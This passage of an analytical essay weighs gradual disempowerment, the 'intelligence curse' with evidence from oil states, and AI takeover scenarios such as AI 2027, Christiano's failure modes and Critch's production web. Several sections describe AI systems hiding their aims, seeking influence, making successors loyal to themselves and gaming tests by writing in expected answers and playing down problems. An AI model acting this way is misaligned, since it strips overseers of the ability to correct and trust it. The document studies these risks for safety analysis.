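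If the cultural loss is only relative, people enjoy art, news and companionship produced mostly by AI, but their own creations have little effect on what others see or believe. If the loss is absolute, the culture harms them, perhaps by keeping them isolated or addicted, or by persuading them that spending resources on humans is wasteful. Wiblin raises the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people would still be the paying customers, so producers would still have to please them. Duvenaud accepts this as long as people keep their money, but he worries that this market would be a small part of a much larger culture that AI systems make for one another.

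Sahoo adds a reason people might not resist. They notice when they lose a job, and probably when their vote stops mattering, but culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge a cultural loss. If AI gradually changed what people wanted, they might feel no loss at all. This is possible but hard to test, because people would be just as quiet if they simply liked the new culture. Telling the two apart would require some other measure, such as people's health or whether they can still leave an AI companion when they decide to.

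### Why wouldn't one system correct another?

Democracies use one part of society to correct failures in another. When markets leave people poor, the state taxes and redistributes. When the state abuses its power, journalists expose it and voters punish it. Kulveit and colleagues expect these corrections to become harder because AI can replace people in the economy, government and culture at around the same time. Earlier machines displaced people from particular kinds of work but left most of their other roles unchanged.

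Power in one system also leads to power in another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising. Governments can use AI to shape what people read. People who grow fond of AI companions may vote for policies that favour AI.

Even a successful fix can move the problem elsewhere, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. For example, a country might have 10 million workers who each earn $60,000 a year and pay 30% of it in tax. Each worker keeps $42,000, and the government receives $180 billion a year for schools, courts and other public services. AI then takes over all the work. The government collects $780 billion a year from AI companies and pays every former worker $60,000, which leaves the same $180 billion for public services. Each former worker is $18,000 a year better off.

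Redistribution has restored people's incomes, but they now depend on the government for money while it no longer depends on them for revenue. Under the old arrangement, a policy that put a tenth of the workforce out of work cost the government $18 billion a year in lost tax. Now, a government that stops paying a tenth of the population saves $60 billion, equal to a third of what it spends on everything else. If those people refuse to cooperate, it loses no revenue. They still have the vote and the courts, but the government's need for money no longer helps protect them.

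The payments also change how citizens relate to each other. Today one person can usually get richer without making a neighbour poorer. If everyone lives on a share of the same fund, a larger payment for one group means less for the rest unless the fund grows, and citizens no longer do the work that makes it grow. Duvenaud fears that each group would have to argue that its way of life deserved more support than other groups' ways of life.

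In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments might also respond too late because visible crises attract attention and money, so analysts who could have studied slow problems spend their time on emergencies. After enough crises, no one in government knows how to deal with the slow problems, and rebuilding that expertise competes with the next emergency. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutional capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with measures such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures depend on the equations and starting values Sahoo chose, so they are not a forecast.

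### Which parts of the argument are observations?

The first claim is a modest observation. The second is partly an observation, because anyone can see that people vote and that offices need staff. But it also depends on how much of people's good treatment comes from their usefulness, which is a harder question about historical causes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of implicit steering is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. It is hard to measure for the same reason.

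In present-day societies, being useful is neither necessary nor sufficient for being treated well. Wealthy countries support pensioners who will never work again, and governments have starved farmers whose grain they relied on. But pensioners live among relatives and voters who work and who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well this support would hold up if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position.

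The fourth and fifth claims start from existing practices, such as clickbait and corporate lobbying, and predict that AI will strengthen them. The third and sixth are almost entirely forecasts. They also assume that AI will keep improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. The sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes this assumption.

The conclusion depends on some of the six more than others. If AI never pursued bad incentives more effectively than people do, institutions could still drift, only more slowly. But the argument fails if implicit steering never mattered much, or if explicit steering is enough on its own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, makes the second objection, arguing that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that people will lose these legal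 powers, but they do need to show that the powers would have little practical effect. So far they have described ways this could happen without showing that it would.

The economist Tyler Cowen also questions whether humans were ever in control. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he expects cheap AI to lead to widespread ownership with plenty of checks and balances. Duvenaud largely agrees that people have never had much control over their civilisation. He thinks they avoided the consequences because every government and economic system needed them, so he sees weak control as a reason to worry.

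Cowen also sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans, and points out that American and Chinese systems are unlikely to cooperate much. But the framework's argument relies on competition rather than collusion, and rivalry between the two countries would intensify that competition. Cowen's better objection is that societies rarely gang up on harmless individuals, even though any one person is already almost powerless against a united society. A defender of the framework can answer that such a person belongs to a much larger group that society needs, and benefits from laws made for the whole group. That answer is weaker if AI ownership is widespread, because most people would then still have something that others wanted.

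Losing influence over AI might also matter less than it seems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, airline passengers usually reach their destination without flying the plane. But airlines need their fares, and passengers can choose another airline. The comparison works only as long as something gives AI systems a similar reason to do what people want.

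### Could the same loops protect good institutions?

Links between systems can spread good influence as well as bad, so the fifth claim is less pessimistic than it sounds. A simple model with invented numbers shows both effects. Each system has a score for people's influence over it. The score is the direct influence people have by taking part in that system, plus a quarter of each of the other two systems' scores.

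| Direct influence | Economy | State | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 in the economy, 0.5 in the others | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 in the state, 0.1 in the others | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 in all three | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If people lose 80% of their direct influence over the economy alone, their total influence over it falls by only 48%, because their influence over the state and culture makes up for some of the loss. If they lose 80% of their direct influence over all three, their total influence over each falls by 80%. If they keep their direct influence over the state, they have nearly twice as much influence over the economy and culture as when they lose it in all three. So the pessimism comes from the prediction that all three systems will lose human participation together. A country that kept real human participation in one of them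 would be much better off, because this would also help people keep some influence over the other two.

The links don't make the loss permanent either, because in this model people who regain their direct influence regain everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need more than feedback, such as a point beyond which people are too weak, too unskilled or too content to take their influence back. Automated security forces or the loss of human expertise could create such a point, but neither follows simply from people having less influence than before.

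### Does extinction follow?

People could lose all say over the future without going extinct, and might even live in comfort for centuries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment and extinction as separate outcomes. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans probably wouldn't survive long after losing control. Duvenaud more tentatively describes a slower way they might die out.

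He expects a good period first, perhaps a long one, in which goods and services get cheaper and better and nobody has much reason to take anything from people living in their luxury apartments. The danger comes once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. By then, an acre owned by one family, with its sunlight, could run millions of digital minds, which many might consider more deserving than the family. Leaving the land to humans begins to look selfish. The family could refuse to sell, but a government could force them to by taxing the land at its new value. Some people already defend property taxes because these taxes push older owners out of houses larger than they need.

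Wiblin objected that Earth is tiny compared with the rest of the solar system, so an economy that could expand into space would give up almost nothing by leaving people half the planet. He added that powerful groups would probably want to settle such questions early to avoid fighting over them. Duvenaud asked who would promise to leave people that land. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. The monkeys might be safe if one government ruled the city and chose to protect the forest, but if the city grows one household at a time, someone living next to the forest will always want a little more room. He concluded that a stable good outcome probably needs strong global coordination, which also frightens him because a bad global arrangement could be just as permanent.

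The weakest step in the argument is the claim that owners would lose their property. The owners of a vast machine economy would need only a tiny fraction of its income to stay alive, and Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they couldn't keep that fraction forever. He compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth, though he says they ended up only a little poorer than before.

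## Do oil states show what happens when governments do not need workers?

Some governments already fund themselves by selling oil, so their income hardly depends on their citizens' work. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI will put most governments and large companies in a similar position, and that these institutions will then stop investing in ordinary people.

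### From hiring freezes to the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine expect automation to start with the most junior jobs in large white-collar firms and move up, a process they call pyramid replacement. These firms hire many graduates every year, give them the simplest tasks and promote some of them. Once AI can do those tasks, a firm can stop hiring graduates and let its junior staff shrink without dismissing anyone. If a firm with 100 juniors stops hiring, and a fifth of those remaining leave or are promoted each year (an invented figure), it has about 33 left after five years.

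Layoffs come later, perhaps when a recession or a bad quarter gives managers a reason to cut costs. Better AI then takes over the work of middle managers until only the top executives remain. At a few firms, the board eventually replaces them too. Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative. They also expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow the process, and senior people to keep their jobs longer in fields that depend on prestige or personal contact.

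Money becomes more powerful as this happens. Today, rich investors can't easily buy excellent work, because talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often unwilling to work on somebody else's project. If AI were as good as a star researcher, investors could run as many copies as they could afford. A venture fund might launch hundreds of AI-run companies without finding human founders. People who start with nothing would lose the usual ways of becoming rich or influential, and those who already had capital would keep their lead. In Drago and Laine's best case, society would resemble a richer but more unequal and static Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can improve their position.

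Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. If people stop bringing in money, a preference for human workers may not save their jobs. Parents may always want human teachers, for example, but governments might stop paying for schools that no longer raise future tax revenue. Drago and Laine accept, though, that states also came to treat people better because of Enlightenment ideas and because richer societies could afford to, and AI would make societies richer still.

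Like gradual disempowerment, the intelligence curse can happen while every AI system obeys its owner. The main difference is that gradual disempowerment may leave nobody in control, whereas under the intelligence curse the owners of AI companies, government leaders and others with a lot of capital stay in control, at least at first. Everyone else loses because those in control no longer gain anything by investing in them.

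### How oil money could weaken democracy

Political scientists developed the theory of the rentier state long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi defined a rentier state as one whose government receives income directly from foreigners, with only a few people involved in producing it. Giacomo Luciani contrasted states that distribute such income with states that depend on domestic production.

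The theory reverses the slogan "no taxation without representation". Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France demanded a say in government when their kings tried to raise taxes. A ruler with oil can govern without taxing people, so they have less to bargain with and less reason to ask where the money goes.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, adds that oil money could help a ruler buy supporters, pay for police and soldiers, and make businesses and civic groups depend on the state. Critics of the tax argument include John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxes in the region had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

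A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia gives the tax argument some support. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports that villagers watched officials more closely when the experiment treated public money as taxes, but not when it treated the money as a windfall. The experiment shows that the source of public money can affect how people behave, though watching a local official is very different from changing a national government.

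### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the theory outside the Middle East with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. He estimated that fuel exports worth about 45% of GDP, the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, lowered a country's score by 1.5 points.

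Oil harmed democracy less in richer countries. In Ross's model, an oil field that produces $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

Taxes seem to explain a small part of the link between oil and weaker democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on sales, incomes and profits were more democratic, and including these taxes in the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But Ross's measure counts taxes on wages and company profits together, so it can't show whether a government that taxed a few AI companies would act like one that taxed millions of workers.

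Comparisons between countries can mistake other differences for the effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in much more than oil. Comparing each country with itself over time prevents its permanent features from producing the result. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in this kind of comparison.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo challenged the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Using data going back to 1800, they examined how democracy changed within countries as oil income rose and fell. Across 163 countries, they found no sign that oil reduced democracy. They also examined individually 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy and resource income moved in opposite directions in only 8 of them and in the same direction in 19, with no clear pattern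 in the other 26.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before roughly 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil income became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross also object that the 53 case studies have no control group. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but much less so than other countries did.

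Andersen and Ross attribute the break to a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They think this helped dictators survive the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s, but say they can't prove it. The effect they measure is also fairly small. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether the break comes in 1980 or 1984. They consider such figures underestimates, because the model averages dictatorships, where oil matters, with democracies, where it may not.

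Later reviews disagree about how general the effect is. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was generally associated with less democracy, though the link varied by region and institutional setting. Ross's 2015 review finds strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships last, but mixed evidence on whether it damages existing democracies.

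Smith and Waldner are more sceptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They point out that since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. They think the curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Some of these tiny states are in the data partly because oil helped them survive as separate countries, and when Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no curse.

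Researchers still disagree, but the best-supported claim is that oil helps existing autocrats keep power. This is much narrower than the claim that governments stop caring about their people when they have other sources of income.

### Why did Norway and Equatorial Guinea turn out so differently?

Norway had been a stable democracy for more than half a century when it found oil. It already had capable officials, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government. Its public fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang and a small circle control the oil wealth. Most people there live in extreme poverty, and in 2010 about 109 of every 1,000 babies died.

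Oman complicates this comparison. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who point out that Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and that an autocrat ruled each for decades. But in Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt pushed the ruler to build a welfare state.

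AI researchers sometimes miss this variation. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's record makes that hard to believe. Omanis didn't get much control over their government, though, so their situation looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment.

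Institutions that existed before the oil may explain much of what researchers have blamed on it. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found evidence of a resource curse when they left earlier institutions out of the analysis. Guyana is a recent example. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue. The ruling party later delayed an election, lost it and refused to leave office for five months.

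Based on interviews with politicians, diplomats and other experts, *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) blames Guyana's crisis on winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country and party leaders with little commitment to democracy, rather than on the resource curse it resembles. The crisis began before oil production was fully under way, and Guyana had violent election disputes long before the discovery. But the large revenues are only a few years old, so a slower effect could still appear.

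This evidence suggests that the same AI income could have very different effects in different countries. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese, and the United States was a rich democracy long before it had any AI income. That should make it less vulnerable than a poor dictatorship that strikes oil, but perhaps not immune. Smith and Waldner describe a study of American states by Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe, using data going back to the late 1920s, which found that oil and coal wealth was associated with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Private companies owned the oil and coal, so some version of the effect may occur without public ownership.

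Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A sharp rise in the share from AI companies would be worth noticing. But as Norway shows, we can't predict from a high share alone how a government will treat its people.

### Where does the comparison with oil break down?

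Oil states still need workers. Their governments can avoid taxing most people, but they employ teachers, nurses, clerks and soldiers, and they need people to run the oil terminals. Oil states therefore show what happens when a government doesn't need taxpayers, which is only part of what Drago and Laine predict.

AI income resembles oil income in that it takes enormous investment to produce, employs few people for the money it brings in, and may go to a small number of owners. But after nationalisation, an oil country typically had one dominant owner, the government, while AI income currently goes to companies. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil became harmful when governments captured the profits, AI income might do little to make governments less dependent on their citizens until governments tax it heavily or take over the companies. If several companies sell similar models, competition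 could also push prices close to the cost of running them, and customers would get most of the benefit.

An oil field can't leave the country, which made it easier for governments to seize the industry in the 1970s. AI companies, as Irwin and colleagues point out, can shift their profits by transferring ownership of software and other digital assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. This gives governments a reason to court the companies, but it also makes it harder to rely on them for revenue. A country with no large AI companies might lose its tax revenue from wages and get little to replace it. Its government wouldn't be a rentier state, and it might be unable to afford to help its people even if it wanted to.

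Oil states sell most of their oil abroad, so they can grow rich even if their own citizens are poor. AI companies have customers at home as well as abroad, so mass poverty would reduce their sales. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich people could increasingly trade with one another in land, energy, computing and robots, and that wealthy owners might spend their money on projects such as colonising Mars. This may be possible, but oil states are not an example of it, because they have always sold their oil to economies full of human workers.

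The comparison probably understates the danger from automated police and armies. Rulers can pay soldiers with oil money, but they still need the soldiers. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their militaries without having more military personnel. Iran under the Shah spent much of its oil wealth on the military, and a revolution still overthrew him in 1979. If AI surveillance and armed drones made revolts hopeless, rulers would no longer face the threat that helped Omanis get public services, and they could take back concessions they had already made. Oil also runs out, which gives countries like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries, and AI would not give them that reason.

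The analogy is therefore strongest as a warning about countries that are already autocratic. Oil income has probably helped their rulers stay in power, and AI could provide similar income while also reducing their need for soldiers and officials. The analogy is much weaker as a prediction that established democracies will abandon their citizens. Norway has encouragingly remained a democracy, but Norwegians kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army after the oil money arrived, so its example can't show what would happen if a government no longer needed them to.

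## How does a gradual loss of control differ from a sudden AI takeover?

Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse can both happen with AI that does exactly what its owners ask. The older worry in AI safety is about a misaligned system that doesn't do what its owners ask. In the usual version, it becomes far more capable than people, hides its aims and seizes control before anyone can stop it. Unemployment matters little in that scenario, because the AI can overpower people without first making them economically useless. The distinction between gradual and sudden isn't sharp, though, because some gradual scenarios end in a sudden breakdown and the best-known takeover scenario lasts for years.

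### A takeover that lasts for years

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario AI 2027 with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI mainly to build better AI, so each model speeds up work on the next. By September 2027, a model called Agent-4 does most of the company's research. It has learned to care about succeeding at that research and treats OpenBrain's safety rules as an annoying constraint. Staff find signs that it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. A memo leaks, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor about two months behind.

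In one of the story's two endings, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which becomes indispensable to the company and the government and strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. Robot factories spread, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and returns to older models that people can monitor more easily. Humanity survives, but a small group controls the most powerful AI in the world.

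Job loss plays a minor part in both endings of the AI 2027 scenario. Junior programmers struggle to find work in 2026, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In the ending where everyone dies, most other jobs disappear only after the AI has gained the upper hand. By then the AI is advising politicians, who treat the unemployed so generously that people are happy to be replaced.

In December 2025, the AI 2027 team published a new forecasting model. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than their original model had, mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

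### Good scores and hidden aims

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a slow and a sudden way things could go wrong if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. He doubted that a catastrophe would instead begin with one powerful system surprising its creators.

A gradual loss of control comes from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. It is fairly easy to find out by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but much harder to find out what would help him decide whether she deserves his vote, because nobody can score that result quickly. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep whatever scores best. For example, if a police force used AI to reduce reported crime, the AI might succeed by discouraging people from reporting crimes.

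At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, choosing measures also requires AI, which people must in turn judge by some measure. Investors still own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has had the effects they wanted. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and a state that slows down falls behind the others. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

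The sudden failure comes from systems that seek influence. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that perform well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well, because good performance gets it deployed. Testing whether it seems helpful and honest might not catch it, since appearing that way would be its best strategy.

Christiano thought it very plausible that AI systems would seek influence by default, but didn't know how often this would happen. He argues that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But he also notes that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is capable enough to scheme.

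More recent evidence supports part of this. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the safety organisation Redwood Research describes current systems that write the expected test answers directly into their code, train on the test data and play down problems in their work. These systems appear to pursue good scores, though so far rather incoherently. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes this from a system that seeks influence over the work AI does after deployment, and would even give up reward to get it. Such a system is much closer to what Christiano feared, but cheating on tests is only weak evidence that one exists.

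In Christiano's sudden scenario, influence-seeking systems behave well for years because being useful gains them influence. Some fail early. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures. The systems no longer gain anything by cooperating, and they are too capable for people to remove.

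### Competition without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes the production web, a scenario that could happen without anyone planning it or any single AI system being responsible. It starts with software that helps managers run their companies. The software becomes good enough to direct staff by itself, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Automated companies make deals faster, so they prefer to trade with one another. Eventually, companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing can supply everything the others need without buying from people or selling to them.

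Most people welcome the early stages. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The low prices make the companies hard to challenge in court, because American antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Regulators can't follow transactions that happen at machine speed in digital currencies. Even company directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for food and electricity. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, none of which the machines need.

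Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers, or banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same each time because automating keeps giving companies a competitive advantage. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one member away. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little while its competitors carry on.

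Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with an earlier version of the idea, the "ascended economy" of companies that operate without people. Alexander later co-wrote AI 2027, the takeover scenario.

The weakest part of the production web scenario is its account of what happens to the companies' owners. The companies' goals are opaque patterns that the software learned from successful businesses, so the AI is arguably misaligned from the start. Researchers disagree about whether the companies would still exhaust the water supply if each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders, who need water to survive.

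In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already named this kind of harm structural risk. Analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone has bad intentions, and accidents, where a system malfunctions, but both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Structural risk comes from the incentives that technology creates or that people face when they use it. For example, on one disputed account of the First World War, railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely, which helped turn a crisis into a war even though the trains worked perfectly.

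Their most useful example is a 2018 crash that looked like an accident at first, in which an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. A better vision system wouldn't have saved the victim, because engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its rivals, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

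Zwetsloot and Dafoe list worker displacement as one example of structural risk. The hammer manufacturer fits this category well because the robots work as intended and the owner means no harm.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, turned the question of responsibility into a full classification. They ask up to five questions about the people behind an AI technology that harms society:

1. Is one identifiable group mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the cause is diffusion of responsibility, as in the production web.
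2. Did the group expect it to have a major impact? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, the impact was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they were wilfully indifferent.
5. Were they acting for a state? Depending on the answer, the case is state or criminal weaponisation.

An insurer that knowingly lets its AI delay valid claims to raise profits would count as wilfully indifferent. If every employer replaces its staff because the others are doing so, responsibility is diffuse. The classification has no separate category for an AI takeover, because it sorts cases by the makers' intentions rather than the AI's goals. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* notes that it also ignores how many people take part. So a coup by five officials and a war fought by a whole nation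 could both count as state weaponisation, although only the war needs public support.

The classification is more useful for choosing remedies. Courts and auditors know whom to investigate when one company is wilfully indifferent, but auditing each company separately can miss the problem when responsibility is diffuse. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and briefly cut the value of American shares by more than $1 trillion, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms as strictly as food and drugs, with institutions that monitor how automated systems interact worldwide and check whether people could still shut them down.

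### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes scenarios by how the damage happens. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a superintelligent AI turning the planet's resources into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

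Her example is set in 2040 and combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalised propaganda make it hard to agree on basic facts. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies resist the taxes that an adequate basic income would require, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

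Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order. Countries dealing with their own emergencies can't help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh treats unemployment as one of several strains that leave society less able to survive a shock, such as a power outage. In Kulveit and colleagues' framework of gradual disempowerment, people can lose control without any such shock. A good basic income would help much more in Kasirzadeh's scenario than in theirs.

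Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. The claim that the collapse would be permanent is therefore the least supported part of the scenario. A permanent collapse would probably need an additional cause, such as a very destructive war.

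She also argues that the harms should be monitored together because their interactions are complex, much as financial regulators watch for risks that no single bank creates. This is her response to the objection that so many interacting harms are too complicated to predict.

### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Are the AI systems misaligned? | Who acts? | How fast? | Where does job loss enter? | What could stop it? |
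|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, worst ending | Yes, and they hide it | One company's AI, later allied with a Chinese system | Control is lost within about three years | Mostly after the AI has gained the upper hand | Returning to AI that people can monitor, despite the race |
| Christiano, slow failure | Yes, they pursue poor measures of what people want | Companies, investors and governments using AI | No clear turning point | In the background, as human reasoning stops mattering | Better ways to judge AI's work |
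| Christiano, sudden failure | Yes, they seek influence | Many AI systems | A slow build-up, then rapid collapse | Automated institutions make society dependent | Tests that AI can't game, and less dependence |
| Production web | Arguably | Competing companies | Years, or under two in the fastest version | Early, with generous payments | Common rules and a working way to shut the companies down |
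| Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario | Not necessarily | Criminals, companies and states | Years of damage, then a sudden collapse | Adds to instability before the shock | Monitoring across sectors |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Institutions under competitive pressure | Step by step, with no set timetable | Near the start, as people lose leverage | Coordination, and keeping human participation |

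Solving intent alignment would prevent the worst ending of AI 2027 and both of Christiano's scenarios. It would help much less with the last two scenarios in the table, where people or institutions can cause the harm even if the AI is obedient.

The scenarios also imply different early signs. In AI 2027, the crucial evidence is inside one company, and unemployment figures might look normal until it is too late, so a healthy job market would be weak evidence that the risk of a takeover is low. In gradual disempowerment, unemployment figures and the sources of government revenue should change fairly early.

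### How many years could "gradual" mean?

The speed of AI progress partly determines where people lose control. Christiano assumed that AI would spread widely through the economy before it became dangerous. If progress were fast enough, he expected the same basic problems to arise inside an AI lab. In that case, many people might still have jobs when the decisive mistake happened, because companies wouldn't have had time to replace them.

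Speed also affects whether people can correct mistakes. Critch compares a war between automated weapons that lasts minutes with one that lasts years. Either could kill everyone, but only the slower war gives people time to negotiate.

The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains as about two years of progress in one.

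METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, though this figure is very uncertain. People still direct the work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

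The main estimate may be too high or too low. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

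Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster too, but accepted that withholding them made the work harder to verify. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

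*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, puts this finding several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. The comparison is rough, because AI 2027 tracks how much faster AI makes algorithms improve, while METR measured how fast the models' abilities grew. But the main reason for pushing back the scenario's dates was an expectation of less acceleration at this stage, and the finding weakens that reason.

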